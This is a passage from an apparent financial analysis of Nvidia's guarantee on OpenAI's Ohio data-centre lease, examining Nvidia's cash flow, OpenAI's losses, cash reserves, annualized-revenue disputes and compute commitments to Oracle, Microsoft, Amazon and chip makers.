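The full $105 billion is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion in the three months to July. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, is a better measure for comparison, because Nvidia has to pay its suppliers, staff and taxes out of revenue. Nvidia (2026) reported free cash flow of $21.3 billion for that quarter and $69.9 billion for the half year.

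| Yardstick | Quarters needed to pay $69 billion | Quarters needed to pay $105 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to July 2026 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Free cash flow, average of the first two quarters | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Free cash flow, quarter to July 2026 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Free cash flow, quarter to July 2025 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

The last row is a rough stress test. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 was $46.7 billion, about half of what it was a year later. If a slump cut revenue back to that level, Nvidia would need a little over a year of free cash flow to cover the $69 billion and about two years to cover the full cap. A real slump would probably be worse, because in 2025 Nvidia was growing fast and had promised less to its suppliers.

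Nvidia could also stop paying out cash to shareholders. It spent about $26 billion on dividends and buybacks in the July quarter, and at that rate a year without either would save almost as much as the guarantee's full cap. Shareholders would hate that, but SB Energy's lenders would still be paid.

The guarantee looks riskier alongside Nvidia's other promises. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, adds up $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings in AI companies. That total overstates what Nvidia owes, because it includes about $101 billion of shares that Nvidia could sell. But many of those shares are in Nvidia's own customers, and they would lose value in the same slump that made the guarantee expensive.

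Tunguz also found that Nvidia's customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay in July, up from 45 a quarter earlier. The average had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous two years. The increase explains most of the drop in free cash flow between the two quarters. Nvidia attributed the increase to longer payment terms for some investment-grade customers. That is fairly reassuring, though it means Nvidia is now giving more credit to strong customers as well as weak ones.

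Analysts mostly thought Nvidia could afford its guarantees. Morgan Stanley put Nvidia's debt, including guarantees and similar commitments, at 0.4 times its yearly earnings, or about 0.7 times if growth stopped in 2028, according to Vested Finance's *Does Nvidia actually have $200 billion of debt?*. On those estimates, the peak debt would have to roughly double before S&P was likely to consider a downgrade. Vested Finance accepts the arithmetic but worries that the guarantees would come due just as Nvidia's own sales fell. KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) reaches a similar view of seven large companies, including Nvidia. Their disclosed commitments and guarantees grew from $575 billion at the end of 2024 to about $3.2 trillion, and KBRA thinks they can bear this but will have less room to respond to trouble.

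Hoffman compares Nvidia to AIG, the insurer that guaranteed risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis and needed a government rescue. Nvidia's guarantees could all go bad together, as AIG's did. But AIG had to hand over cash as the debt lost value, well before most of the losses occurred. Nvidia owes nothing on an Ohio building until OpenAI defaults, and then has up to a year to decide what to do.

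### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telephone and internet equipment, are the usual examples of the risk suppliers take when they finance their customers. By late 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel had promised around $3 billion, or about a tenth of its revenue. Many of these customers were young telecom companies building networks with borrowed money. When investors stopped funding them, the companies cancelled orders and defaulted at about the same time.

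Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer financing in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. That is around 43% of what it had promised, although some of the money covered ordinary unpaid bills. The same proportion of Nvidia's cap would be $45 billion, which falls between the two reletting examples.

Nvidia's promise is larger than Lucent's was, even after adjusting for Nvidia's greater revenue. The Ohio cap alone is 35% of Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to July, which was about $303 billion.

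The better reason to doubt the comparison with Lucent is that Nvidia generates far more cash. It produced almost $70 billion in six months, whereas Lucent generated little even before the slump. Nvidia's guarantee is also backed by buildings with power connections, which another company could use. Lucent had lent against equipment that was worth little once a customer failed and the market was full of similar gear. However, Lucent's risk was spread over many customers, while Nvidia's entire Ohio guarantee depends on one.

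The customer loans were also a fairly small part of what went wrong at Lucent and Nortel. Lucent lost about $16 billion in its 2001 financial year, and its sales fell by more than half in two years. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought during the boom. If the same happened to Nvidia, the collapse in chip orders would hurt it far more than the payments to SB Energy. Its ability to honor the guarantee on the nine Ohio buildings would then depend on whether it had enough cash left.

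### What the rating agencies did

The rating agencies have not downgraded Nvidia over the Ohio guarantee. S&P raised Nvidia's rating from AA- to AA in June, before the deal, because AI demand was stronger than it had expected. Asianet Newsable noted that S&P also listed a risk that bears directly on the Ohio deal, because spending on AI depends on customers' access to capital markets.

Both major rating agencies acted in November, after the guarantee was public. Moody's kept Nvidia at Aa1, its second-highest rating, but lowered the outlook to stable (Dobler, 2026, *Moody's senkt Nvidias Rating-Ausblick auf stabil*). On 25 November, S&P responded to the turmoil over Huang by warning that it would very likely cut its own rating of Nvidia. It was concerned that directors "may have compromised their independence" (Morales, 2026, *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*).

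S&P expects to lower Nvidia's rating by only one step unless investigations or new revelations damage the business, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). That would return Nvidia to AA-, where it was in the spring, and leave it six steps above BBB-, the rating OpenAI's bankers are hoping for. The downgrade would hardly matter to SB Energy's lenders. They have more reason to watch the investigations, because government limits on Nvidia's business could reduce the cash behind the guarantee.

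## What OpenAI earns, loses and has in the bank

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, and its operating loss was larger than that. It reportedly had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough to cover roughly two and a half to three years of losses at its recent and forecast rates. The first Ohio rent is due in 2028, so OpenAI could probably pay it without more money from investors. But the money would be gone by the end of 2030, when the rent would be $9 billion to $11 billion a year, unless OpenAI had raised more or stopped losing cash.

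OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts. Nearly all of these figures were leaked, and only those for 2025 come from audited statements.

### Revenue and losses since 2025

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times independently verified the figures. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19.2 billion on research and development, which left an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

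The same accounts give a net loss of $38.5 billion, which is a poor guide to whether OpenAI can pay rent. It includes a $41.6 billion non-cash charge, partly offset by other items, for a change in the value of certain investors' rights and warrants. The operating loss, which reflects the cost of running the business, is a better guide.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss, including stock pay | Adjusted operating loss | How the figures came out |
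|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | | Leaked audited accounts |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | About $7.0 billion (estimate) | Documents OpenAI gave shareholders, reported by The Information |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $10.1 billion | Figures OpenAI gave investors, reported by The Wall Street Journal |
| Third quarter | About $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $10.9 billion | An investor call on 10 November, documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, and a Financial Times report |

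*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the most detailed account of the first-quarter results. For the second quarter, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the revenue, and *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026) gives the operating loss.

The two third-quarter losses differ because of stock-based pay, the shares OpenAI gives its staff as part of their wages. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal's documents gave an adjusted operating margin of -109%. On $10 billion of revenue, that is a loss of $10.9 billion. The Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion includes stock-based pay. If "adjusted" leaves out nothing else, OpenAI gave its staff about $2.6 billion of shares in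 the quarter, close to the first quarter's total of about $2.3 billion.

The adjusted loss is closer to the cash OpenAI has to find, because it excludes stock pay, which uses no cash. Stock pay is still a cost, though, because it dilutes existing shareholders. If OpenAI's valuation fell, staff might also want more of their pay in cash.

#### Whether growth is helping

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and AI agents that automate work. Including stock pay, OpenAI's loss fell from $1.84 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.35 in the third.

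However, the loss grew by $1.2 billion, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.5 billion. One good quarter after an unusually bad one is also not much evidence that OpenAI is growing into profit. Over the first nine months of 2026, it lost about $1.57 for each dollar of revenue, barely less than the $1.60 it lost in 2025.

OpenAI chooses to spend most of this money, which is the best argument for optimism. Research and development cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter, so without it the operating loss would have been about $700 million. In a crisis, OpenAI could cut research and put the money toward rent. It probably couldn't do so for long, because customers can switch to a competitor's model within days, and OpenAI's sales stalled this autumn after one disappointing release.

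OpenAI also already handles bills of about this size. Its 2025 expenses included $17.2 billion for Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, compared with about $19.5 billion a year for the full Ohio campus. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat more able to pay than it is, because Microsoft's charges presumably covered computers as well as buildings. Those charges also exceeded OpenAI's revenue that year, so investors in effect paid part of the bill.

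### The dispute over annualized revenue

Annualized revenue is sales from a recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $1 billion in a month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it sells nothing the next month.

OpenAI's version adds the money from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent usage, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The projection is less dependable because customers who pay by use can cut back at any time. OpenAI would not explain its method to Fortune.

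In the autumn of 2026, several very different figures were in circulation:

| Annualized revenue | Date it refers to | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Over $40 billion | Mid-August | OpenAI's sales, plus revenue it had stopped receiving from Microsoft around April |
| Nearly $70 billion | Late September | Probably the full price of sales through cloud partners |
| About $50 billion | End of September | OpenAI's own measure, with only its share of some partner sales |
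| $70 billion or more | End of December | OpenAI's target |
| About $50 billion | End of November | Presumably OpenAI's own measure |

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the $70 billion figure on 29 September. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave a figure of close to $50 billion in documents for its financial backers. The two figures measured different things, so the $20 billion gap was not a fall in sales, though it looked like one.

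#### Net and gross sales

OpenAI sells some of its models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods are legitimate, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

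If the cloud company kept $30 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $70, though each would have $70 left to pay its bills. The $50 billion figure is the right one for judging whether OpenAI can pay rent, because the extra $20 billion was never available to OpenAI.

#### Where the $70 billion came from

Accounts conflict on who produced the higher figure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects them:

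- The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.
- Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event.
- A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.
- The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, stated that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

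The last account suggests that an investor may have simply added 70% to the August figure of $40 billion to get $68 billion. That would have been a mistake, because the August figure already included half a summer's growth and some revenue that OpenAI no longer received. This is a guess, since the investor's calculation isn't public. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI, according to The Information, did not dispute the earlier reports.

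OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion from July through September makes the annualized figure of $50 billion much more believable than the one of $70 billion. At an annualized $70 billion, OpenAI would have sold about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is $2.1 billion a month, less than it was selling in the spring, even though its sales were growing quickly. At $50 billion, it would have sold about $4.2 billion in September and averaged $2.9 billion a month in July and August.

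#### The autumn plateau

The day after the Financial Times report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, this time apparently on its own measure. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, described the target as an attempt to reassure its investors.

OpenAI is very unlikely to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of December. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Korean summary of the report (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). OpenAI would therefore need to grow by 40% in December. November's figure was also about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of roughly $62 billion. Neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much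 as OpenAI had hoped, and the newspaper's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that it saw large opportunities in cybersecurity. Advertising brings in an annualized $3 billion, up from $1 billion in August, but that is only about 6% of total revenue. If total revenue was flat while advertising grew, the rest of the business may have shrunk slightly.

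The plateau hardly affects OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion. Sales in the first nine months came to $22.4 billion, and three months at an annualized $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. The plateau would matter more in 2027, when OpenAI expects its revenue to triple.

Two flat months are weak evidence about the next two years, let alone the next 20. OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter and then by almost 50% in the third, so a successful model could restart growth. But its ability to pay a fixed rent would then depend partly on how customers receive each new model.

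### How fast OpenAI is using up cash

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to a report in The Information cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than its business brings in.

OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). The other three quarters must therefore account for about $41 billion of the year's burn, an annual rate of $55 billion.

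Until the spring, OpenAI's losses were much larger than the amount of cash it used. Its first-quarter operating loss was $9.3 billion, two and a half times the cash it burned. Stock pay accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference. The rest probably came from things such as customers paying in advance and OpenAI paying its suppliers later. At the end of 2025, for instance, it owed Microsoft $3.6 billion.

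That advantage has disappeared. If OpenAI loses as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its adjusted losses from April to December will total about $32 billion, about $9 billion less than the cash it expects to burn. It may be spending the difference on overdue bills, equipment or deposits on future computing capacity. *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), a machine-written Chinese article, attributes the difference to computing purchases, data center construction and hardware development. That explanation is plausible, but the source is weak.

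The reason for the extra spending affects whether OpenAI can pay for the Ohio lease. If OpenAI has been paying in advance for capacity it will use in 2027, some of that spending will reduce later bills. If the business costs more to run than OpenAI expected, the cash burn will continue.

OpenAI's forecasts fit the more comfortable explanation, that it moved spending forward. In the spring it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion. It now expects to burn $45 billion and $40 billion, which barely changes the total, at $85 billion. But the 2026 figure is nearly certain by now, while the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling after being flat since September.

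### What is in the bank

OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박's summary. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a source familiar with the company's finances gave Fortune the same figure. 慢富生活, citing the Chinese news service Cailian Press, puts the amount at over $100 billion, which is consistent with the other reports.

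Some of the money is probably in securities that OpenAI can sell quickly, such as government bonds. At the end of 2025, it had about $40 billion in cash and securities, of which a little under $25 billion was cash. Securities that are easy to sell are almost as useful as cash for paying rent.

The $130 billion is surprisingly large. OpenAI had just over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, after closing a large funding round. Over the next six months the total rose by $57 billion, even though OpenAI burned perhaps $25 billion, so it must have received about $80 billion without closing another round. Most likely, investors in the March round paid in stages. OpenAI could also have borrowed, since it had no debt on 31 March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026).

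OpenAI's total fundraising gives a rough test of how much investors have actually paid. By August it had raised around $180 billion in total, according to Wheatley. If $130 billion is left, it has used only about $50 billion. It burned roughly $30 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $8.5 billion in 2025 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*). That leaves about $12 billion for all the years before 2025, which is possible but tight, since OpenAI's operating loss in 2024 alone was $8.8 billion.

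The $130 billion makes sense only if investors have already paid nearly all of what they promised, or if OpenAI has borrowed. If $30 billion of the $180 billion were still conditional or due later, OpenAI would have about $100 billion to spend. Under normal accounting rules, OpenAI could not count an unpaid promise as cash, which is a good reason to believe its own statement. But the leaked figures don't separate money received from money promised, or show whether OpenAI has set some of its cash aside, for example as deposits for landlords and suppliers.

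OpenAI has no debt, but its balance sheet does not yet include the Ohio rent or most of what it has promised to pay other companies for computing power. It had under $750 million of lease liabilities in March and spent only $46 million on equipment and buildings that quarter, because it rents most of its computing power from those companies.

### The unfinished funding round and the delayed IPO

OpenAI has been trying to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has already lowered the amount and valuation it was seeking and given investors more time to decide. This money cannot safely count toward the rent until investors have paid it.

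At that valuation, OpenAI would sell about 1.6% of itself to raise the $20 billion, which would cover only four to six months of cash burn. If investors hesitate over such a small stake, it is doubtful that OpenAI could quickly raise several times as much.

But investors may object more to the price than to the company. OpenAI is seeking a valuation nearly 50% above the spring's $852 billion, just after its sales stalled. At the spring valuation, it could raise the same $20 billion by selling about 2.3% of its shares. That would displease existing shareholders and embarrass the company, but the money would be worth just as much to SB Energy.

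OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering on 8 June, and analysts thought it might list in the autumn. It now plans to list in 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to do so at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved quickly. Anthropic's offering in November showed that public investors have money for AI labs. A successful listing in 2027 would bring in cash before the first Ohio building opens and let OpenAI sell more shares later. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but that is expensive because it has no credit rating.

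A listing would also force OpenAI to publish audited accounts and a full list of its risks. Until then, outsiders can't tell exactly what the "adjusted" losses leave out, or why cash burn overtook them. Auditors have not yet signed off on any full-year figures for 2026 and could still change the quarterly results. The people leaking figures also have reasons to be selective. OpenAI was raising money when it told investors about its strong third quarter, and news that its sales had plateaued came out while it was still trying to persuade them.

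### How long the money would last

Dividing OpenAI's funds by its cash burn gives a rough estimate of how long it could operate without raising more money. The table counts from the end of September 2026 and uses both the $130 billion that OpenAI reports and a more cautious $100 billion, in case some of the money is conditional or set aside.

| Cash burn | $130 billion would last until | $100 billion would last until |
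|---|---|---|
| $40 billion a year, OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | End of 2029 | Spring 2029 |
| $45 billion a year, expected for 2026 | August 2029 | December 2028 |
| $55 billion a year, the average pace since April 2026 | February 2029 | July 2028 |

In most of these cases, OpenAI would still have money when the first rent came due in 2028. It could run out before then only if it had the lower amount, kept spending at its pace since April, and received no new investment or loans for almost two years.

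Rent for the first 800 megawatts, at $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year, would add only about 4% to the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. If OpenAI meets its forecasts, it will begin 2028 with about $76 billion, enough to cover that rent for decades if it had no other expenses.

OpenAI will have many other expenses, though. One generation of Nvidia systems for the first 800 megawatts would cost $28 billion to $38 billion, between a third and half of that $76 billion. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 may already include some of this. If it doesn't, and OpenAI buys the systems outright, the money will run out roughly eight to ten months sooner.

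OpenAI's current cash can't pay for the later buildings. On SB Energy's schedule, 4.4 IT-GW would be open by the end of 2030, about a year after $130 billion would run out at the lowest burn in the table. OpenAI would have to pay for those buildings from new investment or from profits, which it doesn't yet make.

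## What else OpenAI has promised to buy

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts to buy about $730 billion of computing power from five suppliers, not counting the Ohio rent. Much of that money is due sooner than the rent. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, three times the rent on the full Ohio campus. Its large payments should begin before or around the time the first Ohio building opens.

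Other reported totals are much higher or lower because a compute commitment (a promise to buy or rent computing capacity in future years) can be a firm contract, a conditional one or only a plan.

### What each total counts

| Total | Date | What it counts | Signed or planned | Ohio lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Autumn 2025 | 30 GW of computing, over about eight years | Mostly planned | Not yet signed |
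| $600 billion | February 2026 | Computing through 2030 | Planned | Not yet signed |
| $665 billion | Early 2026 | Purchase commitments, or forecast spending through 2030 | Accounts conflict | Not yet signed |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | Computing through 2030, including new cloud deals | Planned, partly under signed contracts | Possibly anticipated |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Computing and infrastructure, 2026 through 2030 | Planned, partly under signed contracts | Possibly anticipated |
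| $730 billion | November 2026 | Five suppliers' contracts, over their full terms | Signed | Left out |

The $1.4 trillion figure is Sam Altman's. He said in 2025 that OpenAI was committed to spending that much on 30 gigawatts, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). That is about $47 billion per gigawatt. The Financial Times reached a total of about $1 trillion in a similar way in October 2025, multiplying 20 gigawatts of announced deals by OpenAI's own estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark* explains. Totals like these are estimates of what the capacity would cost if OpenAI used all of it, not sums of contract prices.

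The February figure of $600 billion is less than half the earlier one, but it covers fewer years. OpenAI also kept its larger goal. In April it told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). A spending plan that ends in 2030 leaves out most of the cost of any capacity that opens in 2029 or 2030.

By July the plan had grown again, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026) attributes to new agreements with cloud companies. A presentation from that month put the figure at $856 billion, 43% more than in February. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) warns that part of the increase may be a change of definition, because the February figure covered "compute" and the July one also covered infrastructure.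 This spending is OpenAI's largest single expense, according to 金融界's *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026).

The $665 billion is harder to interpret. The Next Web, citing The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements, describes it as purchase commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* gives $665 billion as the cash OpenAI expected to pay out by 2030, and Parekh treats it as an earlier version of the $750 billion forecast. The commitments and the forecast may have been the same size by coincidence, or someone may have mislabeled one as the other. $665 billion is a plausible total for signed contracts, since it is only $65 billion below the November count.

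That November count comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tracker of announced deals. It is the best available measure of what OpenAI has signed, but it records contracts at face value, including any "up to" amounts, so OpenAI may end up owing less. AIStockWire lists data center leases separately, because a company that leases a building often resells the capacity as cloud computing. The listed leases for all companies total $201 billion, about half the estimated rent for the Ohio data center alone, so that list can't include the full Ohio rent either.

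#### How much of Ohio falls before 2030

The Ohio rent would add little to the totals that run only through 2030. If SB Energy keeps to its schedule, OpenAI will have paid roughly $14 billion in rent by the end of that year, less than 4% of what it would owe over the full leases.

The chips matter much more, because filling the 4.4 IT-GW due to open by then would cost $155 billion to $207 billion at Nvidia's prices. If the $856 billion leaves those chips out, OpenAI's real plan is about a fifth larger than it appears in the presentation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal. That deal may have been the Ohio lease, which OpenAI was negotiating at the time. If so, the chips are probably included, but this is a guess.

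The $856 billion plan is $126 billion larger than the signed contracts, and the real gap is wider because some of those contracts run past 2030. In principle, OpenAI could cut the unsigned part if its revenue disappointed. But buying chips for the Ohio site could use up all of that $126 billion, and without them OpenAI would be paying rent on empty buildings.

#### The reported tension between Altman and Friar

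OODA Loop's summary says that spending on cloud computing has caused tension between Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar, ahead of the public offering, but it gives little evidence. It attributes the $750 billion projection to a person with knowledge of it, but gives no separate source for the tension. It doesn't say whether Altman or Friar wanted to slow down, and it quotes no reply from either of them or from OpenAI.

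Friar may be more cautious than Altman, since a finance chief has to find the money and explain the contracts to investors. If so, Altman seems to have prevailed so far, because OpenAI raised its spending plan between February and July and signed the Ohio lease in August.

### The contracts in late 2026

AIStockWire's $730.4 billion figure covers OpenAI's contracts with cloud companies and with Cerebras, which makes AI chips and rents out computing power. OpenAI's agreements with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia mainly set targets for how many gigawatts of chips OpenAI will use.

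| Supplier | Amount | Term and start | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years; large payments expected from about 2027 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed October 2025; term not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | First $38 billion over seven years from November 2025 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | About $22 billion | From 2025 to about 2029 | Partial |
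| Cerebras | About $20 billion | Unclear | Partial |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 | Unclear |
| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips that OpenAI designed | First deliveries due in the second half of 2026 | Unclear |
| Nvidia | 12 GW, or 16 GW with the rest of Ohio | Through 2030 | Unclear |

The Amazon and Cerebras amounts come from subtraction. AIStockWire found $688 billion of OpenAI contracts with no disclosed cancellation terms. Subtracting the Oracle and Microsoft contracts leaves about $138 billion, which is presumably Amazon's. The original Amazon deal was for only $38 billion, according to The Information. CoreWeave and Cerebras together account for $42.4 billion. CoreWeave's contracts were worth $22.4 billion in the autumn of 2025, which leaves about $20 billion for Cerebras.

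OpenAI may be able to cancel the contracts whose terms are marked "not disclosed." It has no public filing of its own, and its suppliers' filings and the announcements don't say whether it can. Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it went public, and two-thirds of their value was non-cancelable, although it can still leave its largest ones if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement. OpenAI's contracts may well be similar, because a supplier that borrows to build data centers has good reason to insist on firm terms. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could delay deliveries or resell capacity it didn't need.

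Several of these deals have changed a lot since 2025.

#### Oracle

The Oracle contract still appears to be for $300 billion over five years. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) gave those terms in late November. Oracle's total backlog had grown to $664 billion by then (Oracle, 2026), but that includes other customers.

On 20 November Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needs to carry out its OpenAI contract. The money includes financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers, according to Ward's *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). According to Oracle's progress report, quoted in The Next Web's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded and pre-empts media reports* (2026), the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained a model Oracle calls Astra-6, was nearly complete. Nvidia's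 newest systems, Vera Rubin, were due to arrive within weeks at the next site, in Shackelford County.

In Ohio, a construction delay would postpone OpenAI's rent. At Oracle, construction is further along and the landlord has its funding, so OpenAI's bills are more likely to come due on schedule.

Oracle's confidence covers only its own side of the deal. In February it said it was "highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", and its shares fell (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). Investors had some reason to be uneasy, since Oracle was vouching for OpenAI's fundraising as well as its business.

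#### Microsoft and Amazon

In October 2025, Microsoft described the $250 billion commitment as "incremental", so it is in addition to whatever OpenAI still owed under earlier contracts for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies loosened their partnership in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company, though Microsoft remains its main one, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. AIStockWire still listed the $250 billion commitment in November, so it seems to remain in effect.

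OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20% and says the payments now run through 2030, with an unpublished cap on the total. If the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, it comes to about $7 billion, more than the yearly Ohio rent would be at the end of 2029.

#### The chip companies

Nvidia's deal has changed most. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* describes the original deal, in which OpenAI would buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power and Nvidia would gradually invest $100 billion to help pay for it. The Manila Times reported that by February 2026 Nvidia was instead completing a $30 billion investment. The purchases have meanwhile grown to 12 gigawatts, so OpenAI has to find more of the money elsewhere.

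The $90 billion often given for AMD's deal is the hardware revenue AMD could earn from it, not a contract price. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which would help OpenAI pay if the share price held up. Broadcom has not published financial terms for its deal, and the usual estimate of $350 billion comes from multiplying the deal's 10 gigawatts by a typical cost per gigawatt.

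### Why Nvidia's $600 billion overlaps with the cloud contracts

In the August essay about Ohio, NVIDIA put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems through 2030, or about 16 gigawatts if NVIDIA backs the rest of the Ohio campus. It valued the opportunity at roughly $600 billion.

The essay doesn't make clear whether the $600 billion is for 12 or 16 gigawatts. Sixteen fits better, because it works out to $37.5 billion per gigawatt, within the $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects to earn in Ohio, while 12 would work out to $50 billion. At $37.5 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would be worth about $450 billion.

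OpenAI's projects may need closer to $450 billion than $600 billion by 2030, because SB Energy plans to finish the last Ohio buildings in 2032, and buying chips for them two years early would make little sense.

Nvidia's figure also covers the chips that OpenAI will use, whoever buys them. The full Ohio campus accounts for 8 of the 16 gigawatts. Most of the other 8 are presumably in data centers owned by cloud companies, which buy the chips and charge OpenAI to use them. OpenAI's payments to those companies already include the cost of the chips.

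#### One gigawatt at an Oracle site

Oracle is installing Nvidia's systems in Shackelford County for OpenAI to use. Suppose its $300 billion contract pays for the 4.5 gigawatts that the two companies planned in July 2025, and that Oracle fills them with Nvidia systems at $37.5 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt then looks like this over the five years:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Oracle | $66.7 billion |
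| Oracle's payments to Nvidia for chips | $37.5 billion |
| Both headlines added together | $104.2 billion |
| What OpenAI pays | $66.7 billion |

Adding up the headline totals overstates OpenAI's bill by 56% because it counts spending on chips twice. Oracle borrows money to buy the chips and later recovers it from OpenAI, so across 4.5 gigawatts, about $169 billion would appear in both Oracle's total and Nvidia's.

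The same mistake affects the grand total. Nvidia's $600 billion and the $730 billion of signed contracts add up to $1.33 trillion. If the 8 gigawatts outside Ohio are all in those suppliers' data centers, $300 billion of that is counted twice, and the correct total is about $1.03 trillion. The overlap is probably a little smaller, because OpenAI also leases a Texas building from SB Energy, and the rent there presumably doesn't include chips.

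A single chip can even count toward three totals. CoreWeave rents computing power to Microsoft, and The Irish Times reported that some of it may reach OpenAI through Microsoft. In that case, Nvidia would count the sale of the chips, CoreWeave its contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft its contract with OpenAI.

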